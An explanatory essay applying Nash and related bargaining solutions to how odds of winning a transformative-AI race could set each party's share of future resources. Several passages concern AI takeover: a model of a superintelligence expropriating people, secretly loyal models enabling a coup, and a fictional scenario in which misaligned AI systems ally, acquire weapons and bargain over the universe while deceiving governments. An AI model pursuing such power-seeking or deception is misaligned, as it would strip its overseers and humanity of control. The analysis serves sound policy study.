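# Power at the arrival of transformative AI as the starting point for dividing the future

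## What does it mean for power to set each side's share of the future?

Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how parties divide something when each is free to refuse, starts from what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose two parties can share 100 units of a resource if they agree, but the first would have 90 and the second 5 if they don't. The first party will turn down any offer below 90, and the second any offer below 5, so every deal both would accept gives the first between 90 and 95 and the second between 5 and 10. The first party would refuse an even split, however good the second party's arguments for it are.

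Since about 2013, a few writers have applied this reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If one laboratory or state could use such AI to take nearly everything, the others would be bargaining from roughly the position of the party with 5. This affects bargaining even before anyone has won, because a party that will probably win can refuse offers that a party with poor odds would gladly accept. A party's chance of winning a technological race therefore affects how much of the long-term future it can bargain for, possibly including the resources of other stars.

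### From a threat to a share

Economists call what each party gets without an agreement, here (90, 5), the disagreement point or threat point. The feasible set is every outcome the parties could bring about by agreeing, which here means every way of splitting 100 units or fewer. The surplus is the amount an agreement makes available beyond the minimum the parties would together accept. That minimum is 95, so the surplus is 5.

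If the disagreement point moves to (50, 45), the resource is the same size and the surplus is still 5, but the second party can now count on at least 45. Nearly all of the difference between a poor share and a good one comes from the disagreement point, because the parties bargain over only the last 5 units.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal from the acceptable range. The best-known one comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash described outcomes by their utility to each party, a number that reflects preferences over gambles as well as certainties. If a party likes one outcome as much as a coin toss between two others, the utility of that outcome is halfway between the utilities of the other two. The parties in the model are highly rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. They can also agree to choose between deals by lottery,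 so any mixture of two feasible deals is also feasible.

Nash then asked what a reasonable solution would have to look like, and imposed four conditions. The parties never settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. If they would choose some deal from a large set of options, and some of the options they passed over then disappear, they still choose that deal. And the units in which anyone writes down a party's utility make no difference, since those units are arbitrary. Only one rule meets all four: choose the feasible deal that maximises

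(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

where u1 and u2 are the parties' utilities from the deal, d1 and d2 are their utilities at the disagreement point, and neither party ends up below its own d.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is worth zero to both parties and the deal with the largest product of utilities is at (1, 1). If a feasible deal had utilities adding up to more than 2, the parties could mix it with (1, 1) in a lottery and reach a product above 1, which contradicts 1 being the largest. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. If every deal in that square were available, the first two conditions would require the choice to be (1, 1). By the condition about discarded options, (1, 1) must still be the choice when the deals outside the feasible set are removed.

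With 100 units to share and utility equal to units, the product of the parties' gains is largest when each gains 2.5, which gives the first party 92.5 and the second 7.5. If the second party instead valued every doubling of its holdings equally, it would get about 7.3, because a party that minds risk more does slightly worse under Nash's rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. When utility equals units, that largest gain is 5 for each party, so each gains half of it and the split is again 92.5 and 7.5.

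Nash's paper considers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In an AI race, however, each side's spending lowers the other's odds of winning, and sabotage lowers them more directly. The parties can therefore change the disagreement point as well as bargain from it.

### What there is to divide

A disagreement point as lopsided as 90 to 5 would be unusual between large states today. The case for expecting one rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe possible scenarios in which the first to build AI far beyond human ability gains such an advantage and could end up determining the future entirely. They do not estimate how likely this is. US President Donald Trump made a cruder version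 of the claim in July 2026, telling reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article from a Geneva security-policy centre.

The resources at stake may also be far greater than anything states have fought over before. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring, within some years, self-replicating spacecraft that can cross intergalactic distances at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light. They estimate that these spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars if no other civilisation stands in the way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and it counts races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems of that period.

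Dividing the reachable universe is easiest before the first probes leave, as Tomasik (2013) pointed out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. One reason is that agreements get harder to enforce with distance. Messages between distant galaxies would take tens of millions of years, so a faction in one could hardly check whether a faction in another was keeping its side of a bargain. Before launch, the parties could either take separate regions or send out one agreed package everywhere, which would leave less room for cheating.

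### Two ideologies race for the first general AI

Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the long run, gives an example of how odds of winning turn into shares of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if it means losing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

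A compromise can be worth more to both sides than gambling on total victory. The welfarists might eliminate 60% of suffering wild animals but start with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They might keep some examples of every species and fill some gaps with robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50. Both gain 10 because they care about different things, so each can give up what matters little to it but a lot to the other.

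Tomasik holds that when the odds are uneven, each side's probability of winning an all-or-nothing fight determines how to divide the compromise. In an appendix, the essay applies Nash's solution to a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, using an illustrative curve for the best available deals. On this curve, the ecologists' value equals 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists' value is w. From a table of values, Tomasik gets roughly 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. Solving the same curve exactly, at both sets of odds and for both bargaining solutions, gives these figures, with the welfarists first in each pair.

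| Chance of winning | Value of fighting | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50 and 50 | 60.8 and 63.1 | 60.8 and 63.0 |
| 20% and 80% | 20 and 80 | 33.3 and 88.9 | 33.5 and 88.8 |

On this curve, the choice between the two solutions makes little difference, while the welfarists lose 27 points from the shift in odds. The two solutions could differ more on a curve of another shape. The weaker side gets 33 points with a 20% chance of winning, more than its odds alone would suggest, and it gains more by avoiding a fight than the stronger side does. The ecologists give up little in their first concessions, which benefit the welfarists a lot.

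Besides its odds of winning, a side can gain leverage from what it can offer the other. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the first twice as powerful. If both are risk-neutral and their goals exclude each other, a split of two thirds to one third is worth as much to each as racing, so a deal creates no surplus. But if someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside, the staple side can offer to add paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, and the paperclip side may accept. Some agents would still rather race than split the resources. If an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, while a 50% chance of the whole is worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

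In this argument, "power" means a side's expected future strength more than its present strength. Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he thinks it should not settle early for small concessions. The founders of a young company may likewise turn down a buyer because they expect a better price later. Holding out can also leave a side worse off, as when Groupon refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and its market value had fallen below that by 2012.

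### How the question developed

Most of these ideas did not begin with AI. Tomasik credits the political scientist James Fearon with observing that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their odds of victory to a war, and says that the essay draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. AI added the possibility of a single contest that leaves the loser no second chance.

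Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the emphasis to timing. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of its chapter on collaboration, Bostrom argued that collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, although few people take the project seriously at that stage. He proposed a norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, and suggested ways to put it into practice. For instance, states could agree that if any one state's output ever exceeded 90% of the world's, the excess would be shared evenly among everyone. While each state thinks it unlikely to pass that threshold, it would expect to give up very little by agreeing. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed a version for companies, which would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative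 AI.

Bostrom and colleagues explained why such promises might appeal to self-interested parties. Most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. People with that preference should want insurance against losing, which they can get only while the outcome is still uncertain.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, asks whether groups with different moral views could trade their way to a future that each considers nearly as good as possible. For example, one group might shape the Milky Way as it likes and leave the other galaxies to a second group with larger ambitions. Forethought is fairly hopeful about such trades, but says the result of any bargaining is sensitive to how power is distributed and to what would happen without an agreement. Its *Should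 We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a deal in which the United States and China divide future resources before either knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Forethought expects that once they know, the outcome will depend more on threat points and outside options (what a party gets if it leaves the talks for good) than on everyone's combined welfare.

### Predicting a division and approving of it

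All of this can be read as a forecast or as a recommendation, and Nash's founding paper supports both readings. Nash describes the solution as the satisfaction each party "should expect to get", and later refers to "fair bargains". In the example of the 100 units, this fairness covers only how equally skilled bargainers divide the 5 units of surplus. Nash's conditions don't address whether the first party ought to have had 90 to fall back on.

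Tomasik distinguishes between how power will divide the future and how the future should be divided. The essay grants that ideas of fairness and democracy would give everyone an equal say, but states that compromises are necessarily weighted by power ("might makes right"), whether or not anyone likes it. Someone can accept this as a forecast and still reject it as a standard, and the moral objections to power as a starting point are objections to the standard.

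It is close to a truism that no party will knowingly accept less than it expects to get alone, but much less certain that the parties will find and sign a deal near the predicted point. Tomasik offers no data for this second part of the forecast, only some puzzles that count against it. Evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem when they could split it and avoid the injuries. Charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate could agree to redirect some of the money they spend against each other to a cause they both support, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008, but Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. People who hold something sacred often become less willing to compromise on it when offered money.

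Overconfidence may be the most serious difficulty in a race for AI, where nobody can test the odds beforehand. If two sides that are indifferent to risk each think they have a 70% chance of winning, both will demand at least 70 of the 100 units, and no division can satisfy them both.

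## Could one laboratory or state take nearly everything, and what would the others be left with?

A disagreement point of 90 to 5 matters only if the stronger side could take 90 over the other's objections. The proposed ways to gain such a decisive strategic advantage are weapons, economic growth and capturing a government from inside.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state can destroy its attacker's cities even while it is losing, provided some of its weapons survive. An attacker that wanted to take everything would have to find the hidden weapons, destroy them almost simultaneously and intercept any that were launched. Even if it eliminated 99% of a defender's 300 warheads, three would still get through.

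Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe worries that AI could make such an attack possible by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. They also cite James Fearon, whose work on war Tomasik drew on. He replies that countermeasures could thwart these methods, and that even a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it could prove decisive.

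Rival governments will probably disagree about who is right, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that overconfidence on both sides could lead to war, and that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. This is part of their broader argument against racing, which is that at most one party can win, that it may not be the United States, and that racing could start a war or end with nobody in control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it aims to win.

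### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate without attacking anyone, if its economy grew until the others hardly mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility, leaving aside whether other states would use force to prevent it.

Ordinary growth doesn't lead there. If two economies both double every 30 years, the one that starts out eight times larger stays eight times larger. The argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought expects this once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. It represents the process with the formula

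Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster.

Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they share neither goods nor technology. When the larger bloc has grown from 60 to 600, the smaller one has grown from 40 to only 100, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. When the larger bloc reaches 6,000, its share is 98%. The smaller bloc never gets past 120, because the larger one's output goes to infinity first. No real economy can have infinite output, so the formula can only describe growth towards physical limits.

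The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly carry it past half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would put the US at about 70%. Multiplying the American share itself by eight would give more than 100%, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

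No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Because every country's output would fall by the same proportion, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could therefore threaten to stop trading, making the end of trade the disagreement point, and demand terms that keep it on course to dominate.

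Others could copy the leader's technology, which is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems, and customers who buy access to a model can train their own on its output. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by directing production in, say, German factories, and the first self-replicating robots might then appear in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that its companies want to make and that would make the country richer.

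One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* comments that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets any more. The reader thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, which is a lot to assume. Forethought itself is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

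Members of a dominant bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country, whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever harvests the rest will have vastly more energy than anyone who stays behind. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim over 90% of the solar system. But even a claim proportional to output could make a lead permanent. A country with 90% of output would normally lose its lead once it ran out of technologies to discover and the others caught up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime,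 the others would lack the resources to catch up.

Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after artificial general intelligence arrives, and at that rate the $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion. In a later note, Forethought says fast enough doubling is more plausible than it first thought, because the company might by then have AI well beyond the general human level.

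### What a laboratory has and what its government could take

A company on this path would have to keep its own government from intervening for the whole nine months. The company would have its trained models, the people who know how to build the next ones, and whatever chips and electricity it owns or rents, but the government has courts, police and an army. Forethought notes that the government would also have very strong national security reasons to intervene.

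A laboratory's chance of finishing first is worth less if the government can take control of the winner. Suppose three American laboratories each have a 25% chance of finishing first, and the government could take control of the winner nine times out of ten. Each laboratory then has a 2.5% chance of keeping the prize, while the government has a 67.5% chance of ending up with it. The government also doesn't have much reason to care which of the three wins.

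The calculation would change if a small group took over the government. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but obedient AI systems could replace these people. Forethought mentions a coup mainly because it would keep others from copying the leader. A group that controlled an automated state and economy could block exports that ordinary politics would allow.

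Sceptics of such plots say that many people would have to go along. An executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal would need the staff who train it to cooperate for months without anyone alerting the board or the government. The company would also need a lead so large that no rival could respond. Others find it easier to imagine a company's whole leadership acting together against outsiders, since companies have done very bad things when they expected no punishment.

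### How far apart the developers were in late 2026

All of these routes start from a lead, and the leads at the end of 2026 were short. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their positions have shifted repeatedly. By one calculation from a combined index of 37 benchmarks, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the frontier's trend line to 5.7 months behind it since April 2024, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind.

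Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The reports from 2026 point in different directions:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Gap between China and the US |
|---|---|---|
| June | Benchmark scores, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year |
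| October | Model performance, China Daily | About 3% |
| November | Time, Tom's Hardware | Possibly up to nine months |

The June figure comes from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the October one from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily. Ahmed (2026) makes the least favourable forecast for China in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. The figures don't necessarily conflict. When the best models are close to full marks on a test, a rival can score within a few per cent of them and still be many months behind.

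China's capability is also spread over dozens of companies. Gul cites the food-delivery company Meituan, which in June 2026 released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, placed third on an independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. If that continues, a party with enough computing power will be about four months behind the frontier even if it has no laboratory of its own.

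### Why a few months could mean more than in 2024, or less

A lead of a given length now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. A four-month lead amounts to 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one.

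METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a developer seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

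The leader's own models may widen the gap by speeding up its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a four-month lead there would contain eight months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the redactions as a way to keep confidential information from accelerating other developers. So at least one leading company already tries to slow copying, and its rivals and its government have to guess at its odds of winning.

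A lead may mean less than these trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks AI was completing at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models also remain weak at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. If judgment is what limits research or weapons development, a rival that is months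 behind on coding may be barely behind in those fields.

### Why a superintelligence might not take everything

Even a party that could take everything might not want to. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys as long as people can still punish theft and punishing costs them less than the theft would.

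Thompson then weakens the human position step by step. First the superintelligence becomes too strong to punish but has rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If it is patient enough, it takes only part of the zinc so that they stay. Next Thompson removes the rivals. People are now trapped, but they will still produce less if they lose everything, so the superintelligence compares a one-time grab with a permanent tax. Let S be what it gets from stealing everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period once production has collapsed, and T what it gets from a tax in every period. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a unit next period compared with one now. It prefers to tax if

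δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, it taxes whenever δ is at least about 0.74. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and so to meet this condition easily.

In the last version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. A fairly patient superintelligence then pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that it would take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed to restrain it.

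The credit version depends on a rule of the game that the superintelligence cannot take its payment back once people have delivered the zinc. It is not clear what would stop it from doing so outside the game.

A more general problem is that the model assumes human output stays valuable. Thompson defends this by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc but would have more important work to do. Yet people also use land, energy and materials. If machines could produce more from those same resources, stealing them would raise later income instead of reducing it. In the example, if s were 50 rather than 5, stealing would beat the tax of 30 in every period, so patience would not make taxing the better choice. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that they could pay it to limit the damage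 it does to them, but this would require them to have something it wants.

The same reasoning applies to a state that wins with AI it controls. Conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered to farm, work and pay taxes, which gave those people some leverage. A victor with machines for all of that would need them much less. So in Thompson's model, the losers get a payoff above zero only while their work is worth more than the resources they use.

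### Would existing property survive?

Some people expect a gentler outcome, in which property rights carry over and people who hold shares in AI companies today eventually use them to buy moons or galaxies. The losers of the race would then keep what they own and could buy a share of the winner's gains.

Critics answer that property has always rested on someone's power to enforce it. The Aztecs were rich, and the Spanish took their gold because they were stronger. A superintelligence might ignore human property rights, or respect them formally and persuade the owners to sign everything away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's claims to avoid fighting, but that arrangement would not include people.

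Those who think the existing order could survive note that companies already try to train their models to follow written rules, which include obeying the law. If that training works, it could continue, partly because the rich and powerful people who oversee the training have an interest in preserving that order. A second argument comes from evolutionary game theory. In contests over territory, animals that fight for what they already hold but give way to earlier occupants do better than animals that always fight or always yield. Powerful AI systems might follow a similar convention, and might respect even weak owners' property because taking it could undermine the convention among the AIs themselves.

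Both sides treat property as dependent on the choices of whoever is strongest. Even if a company keeps full control of its AI, most of its shareholders would have no direct influence over the system's goals during a rapid takeoff. The executives and officials who did have influence would decide whether to honor the shares. A share certificate or a land title is therefore weak evidence of what its owner could keep without an agreement.

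### Three AI systems divide space

In a fictional scenario from 2026, AI systems negotiate how to divide the universe. An American system that has its own goals forms an alliance with a similar Chinese system against a third system, which is loyal to the United States. The two allies acquire conventional and biological weapons and help other countries automate their armed forces. At one point, they estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They then offer the loyal system a deal: it can do as it likes with Earth if it agrees to split the rest of the universe. The Chinese system gets 50% of space, its American ally gets 25%, and the loyal system manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

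The two allies would probably lose an all-out war, yet together they get three quarters of space. In the scenario, they get this much because they could do terrible damage while losing, and because the loyal system, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk everything. The Chinese system gets twice as much as its partner because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government. The author chose these shares rather than deriving them from a model, and thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse into world war. China's leaders, who supplied much of the power behind the largest share, know only about the public arms-control treaty that accompanies the deal, and they later lose their government.

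## How does a chance of winning become a share?

A party that receives an offer has to compare it with its prospects in the race. In 2026, Forethought made this comparison for its imagined deal between the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. If they race, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the loser is left with 1. If they make a deal, they have 10,000 units to divide. The example assumes that both countries agree on the odds of winning and that the race itself uses up no resources.

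### What each side would accept instead of racing

Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Setting utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of resources captures this, and makes winning worth 4 and losing worth 0. If the leader wins with probability p, racing is worth 4p to the leader and 4(1 − p) to the trailing party.

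The next step is to turn these utilities back into resources. A party's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount it values as highly as the gamble. For the leader, that is the amount r for which log10(r) = 4p. The two certainty equivalents are therefore

leader: 10^(4p)

trailing party: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, both come to 10^2, or 100 units. Each country would rather have 101 units for certain than toss a coin for either 10,000 units or 1, even though the toss yields about 5,000 units on average. This is because falling from 100 units to 1 would hurt it as much as rising from 100 to 10,000 would help it.

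Subtracting both certainty equivalents from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Trailing party's minimum | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, both parties would accept any deal that gives the leader between 40% and 99.97% of the resources. Both would accept an even split as long as that chance is no higher than about 92%. The surplus from a deal shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, which is one reason Forethought wants countries to make deals early.

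The least a trailing party would accept can be less than what it has today. In this example, China starts with 10 units, but if its chance of winning is 10%, it would accept 3 units rather than race. Its minimum is below 10 units whenever its chance is below 25%. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the same point about bargaining between humans and AI systems. If one side can make a breakdown of the talks painful for the other, a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

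### Choosing one deal from the range

A range from 40% to almost 100% is too wide to be much of a forecast. The bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky each pick a single deal from it, but Forethought doesn't apply them. Applying Nash's solution means finding the number of units x for the leader that maximises

(log10(x) − 4p) × (log10(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p))

At p = 0.9, the leader gets about 8,847 units and the trailing party gets about 1,153. The trailing party's utility still rises far more, from 0.40 to 3.06, while the leader's rises from 3.60 to 3.95.

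The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The leader would gain at most 0.40, if the trailing party received only its minimum, and the trailing party would gain at most 3.38, if the leader received only its minimum. Each party gets 82% of its largest possible gain when the leader has 8,490 units.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a third rule, the relative utilitarian solution, deserves a place in textbooks beside these two. It rescales each party's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the party's best acceptable deal counts as 1, and then picks the deal with the largest sum. A simpler fourth option would be to give each party its minimum and half of the surplus units. The leader's share under each of the four is as follows:

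| Leader's chance of winning | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian | Half the surplus units each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 69.9% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

When the leader has a 90% chance of winning, halving the surplus units gives the trailing party much more than Nash's rule does, because halving doesn't account for how much the parties value those units. Moving from the equal split to Nash's deal takes 1,858 units from the trailing party, which lowers its utility gain by 14% and raises the leader's by 42%. The move therefore increases the product of the two gains, which Nash's rule maximises.

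The first three rules are closer to each other. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart such rules can get. If each party's largest possible gain counts as 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals are at most 0.372 apart. In the most extreme case, Nash's rule gives one party half of its largest gain and the other all of its own, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both two thirds. In Forethought's model at 90%, the two deals are about 0.06 apart.

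Steinerberger also notes that Nash's rule tends to react more strongly to one side's advantage, which fits the table. The difference is small relative to the leader's share, but the trailing party gets 15.1% under one rule and 11.5% under the other, so it would have good reason to dispute the choice of rule. Steinerberger mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

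### When the share equals the odds

Now suppose that both countries value every unit equally, so utility is linear in resources. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it would need about 9,000 units to give up the race, and the trailing country would need about 1,001. These add up to one unit more than the 10,000 available, because Forethought doesn't include the one unit the loser keeps in what the countries can divide. If that unit is included, the surplus is exactly zero, as it was for Tomasik's paperclip and staple agents. The only deal both countries could accept then gives each a share almost exactly equal to its chance of winning.

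With logarithmic utility, the shares also come out close to the odds, but for a different reason. In the Nash deal, the leader's share times its utility gain equals the trailing party's share times its utility gain. If the prize is enormous, each party gains mostly by avoiding the risk of losing the race. The leader had a 10% chance of losing and the trailing party a 90% chance, so the trailing party gains about nine times as much utility. Its share must then be about a ninth of the leader's, or 10% against 90%. In Forethought's model, the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser, and Nash's rule gives the leader 88.5%. If the winner got 10^20 times as much, the leader's share would be 89.7%.

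Matching shares to odds is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb when the parties feel the same way about risk. It can be badly wrong when they don't. If the trailing party has a 10% chance of winning, Nash's rule gives it the following shares:

| | Trailing party has logarithmic utility | Trailing party has linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has logarithmic utility | 11.5% | 37.8% |
| Leader has linear utility | 1.9% | 10% |

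A leader that is afraid of losing would settle for 40% of the resources, so a trailing party willing to gamble can bargain for more than a third. If instead the leader is willing to gamble and the trailing party is afraid of losing, the leader won't accept less than 90%, and the trailing party will accept very little of the remaining 10%. The odds of winning are the same in all four cases, so an estimate of the trailing party's share based only on the odds could be off by a factor of 20.

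*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that a party can be more cautious than another about every gamble between good outcomes and still be the tougher bargainer. Economists' long-standing teaching that the party less averse to risk bargains harder is therefore less robust than it seems. Under Nash's rule, a party's bargaining strength depends on how it feels about gambles that could end badly for it, including those in which the talks break down. Statements about how a government would feel about controlling one galaxy or two would therefore not be much use for predicting its share.

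Caution can even help a party if the deal itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms it needs to sign. A treaty to share space could carry this risk, because a state that stops racing might later find that its rival had not. A cautious trailing state could then refuse terms it would accept if it trusted the treaty.

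Fear of losing can also let two overconfident sides agree. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, if each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would accept as few as 631 of the 10,000 units. Even if each thought it had a 92% chance, both would accept an even split.

### Why the trailing party's share falls towards zero

All four rules leave the trailing party with very little when the leader is almost certain to win. The reason is that the leader won't accept less than its certainty equivalent. As a fraction of the 10,000 units, that minimum is 10^(−4(1 − p)), so the most the trailing party can get is

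1 − 10^(−4(1 − p))

The largest share the leader would concede to the trailing party is 60% when the leader's chance of winning is 90%, 8.8% when it is 99%, and 0.9% when it is 99.9%. When the leader is nearly certain to win, this limit is about nine times the trailing party's chance of winning. A rule that is generous to the trailing party can bring its share closer to the limit, but the leader would reject anything above it. With linear utility, the limit is lower, at roughly the trailing party's chance of winning.

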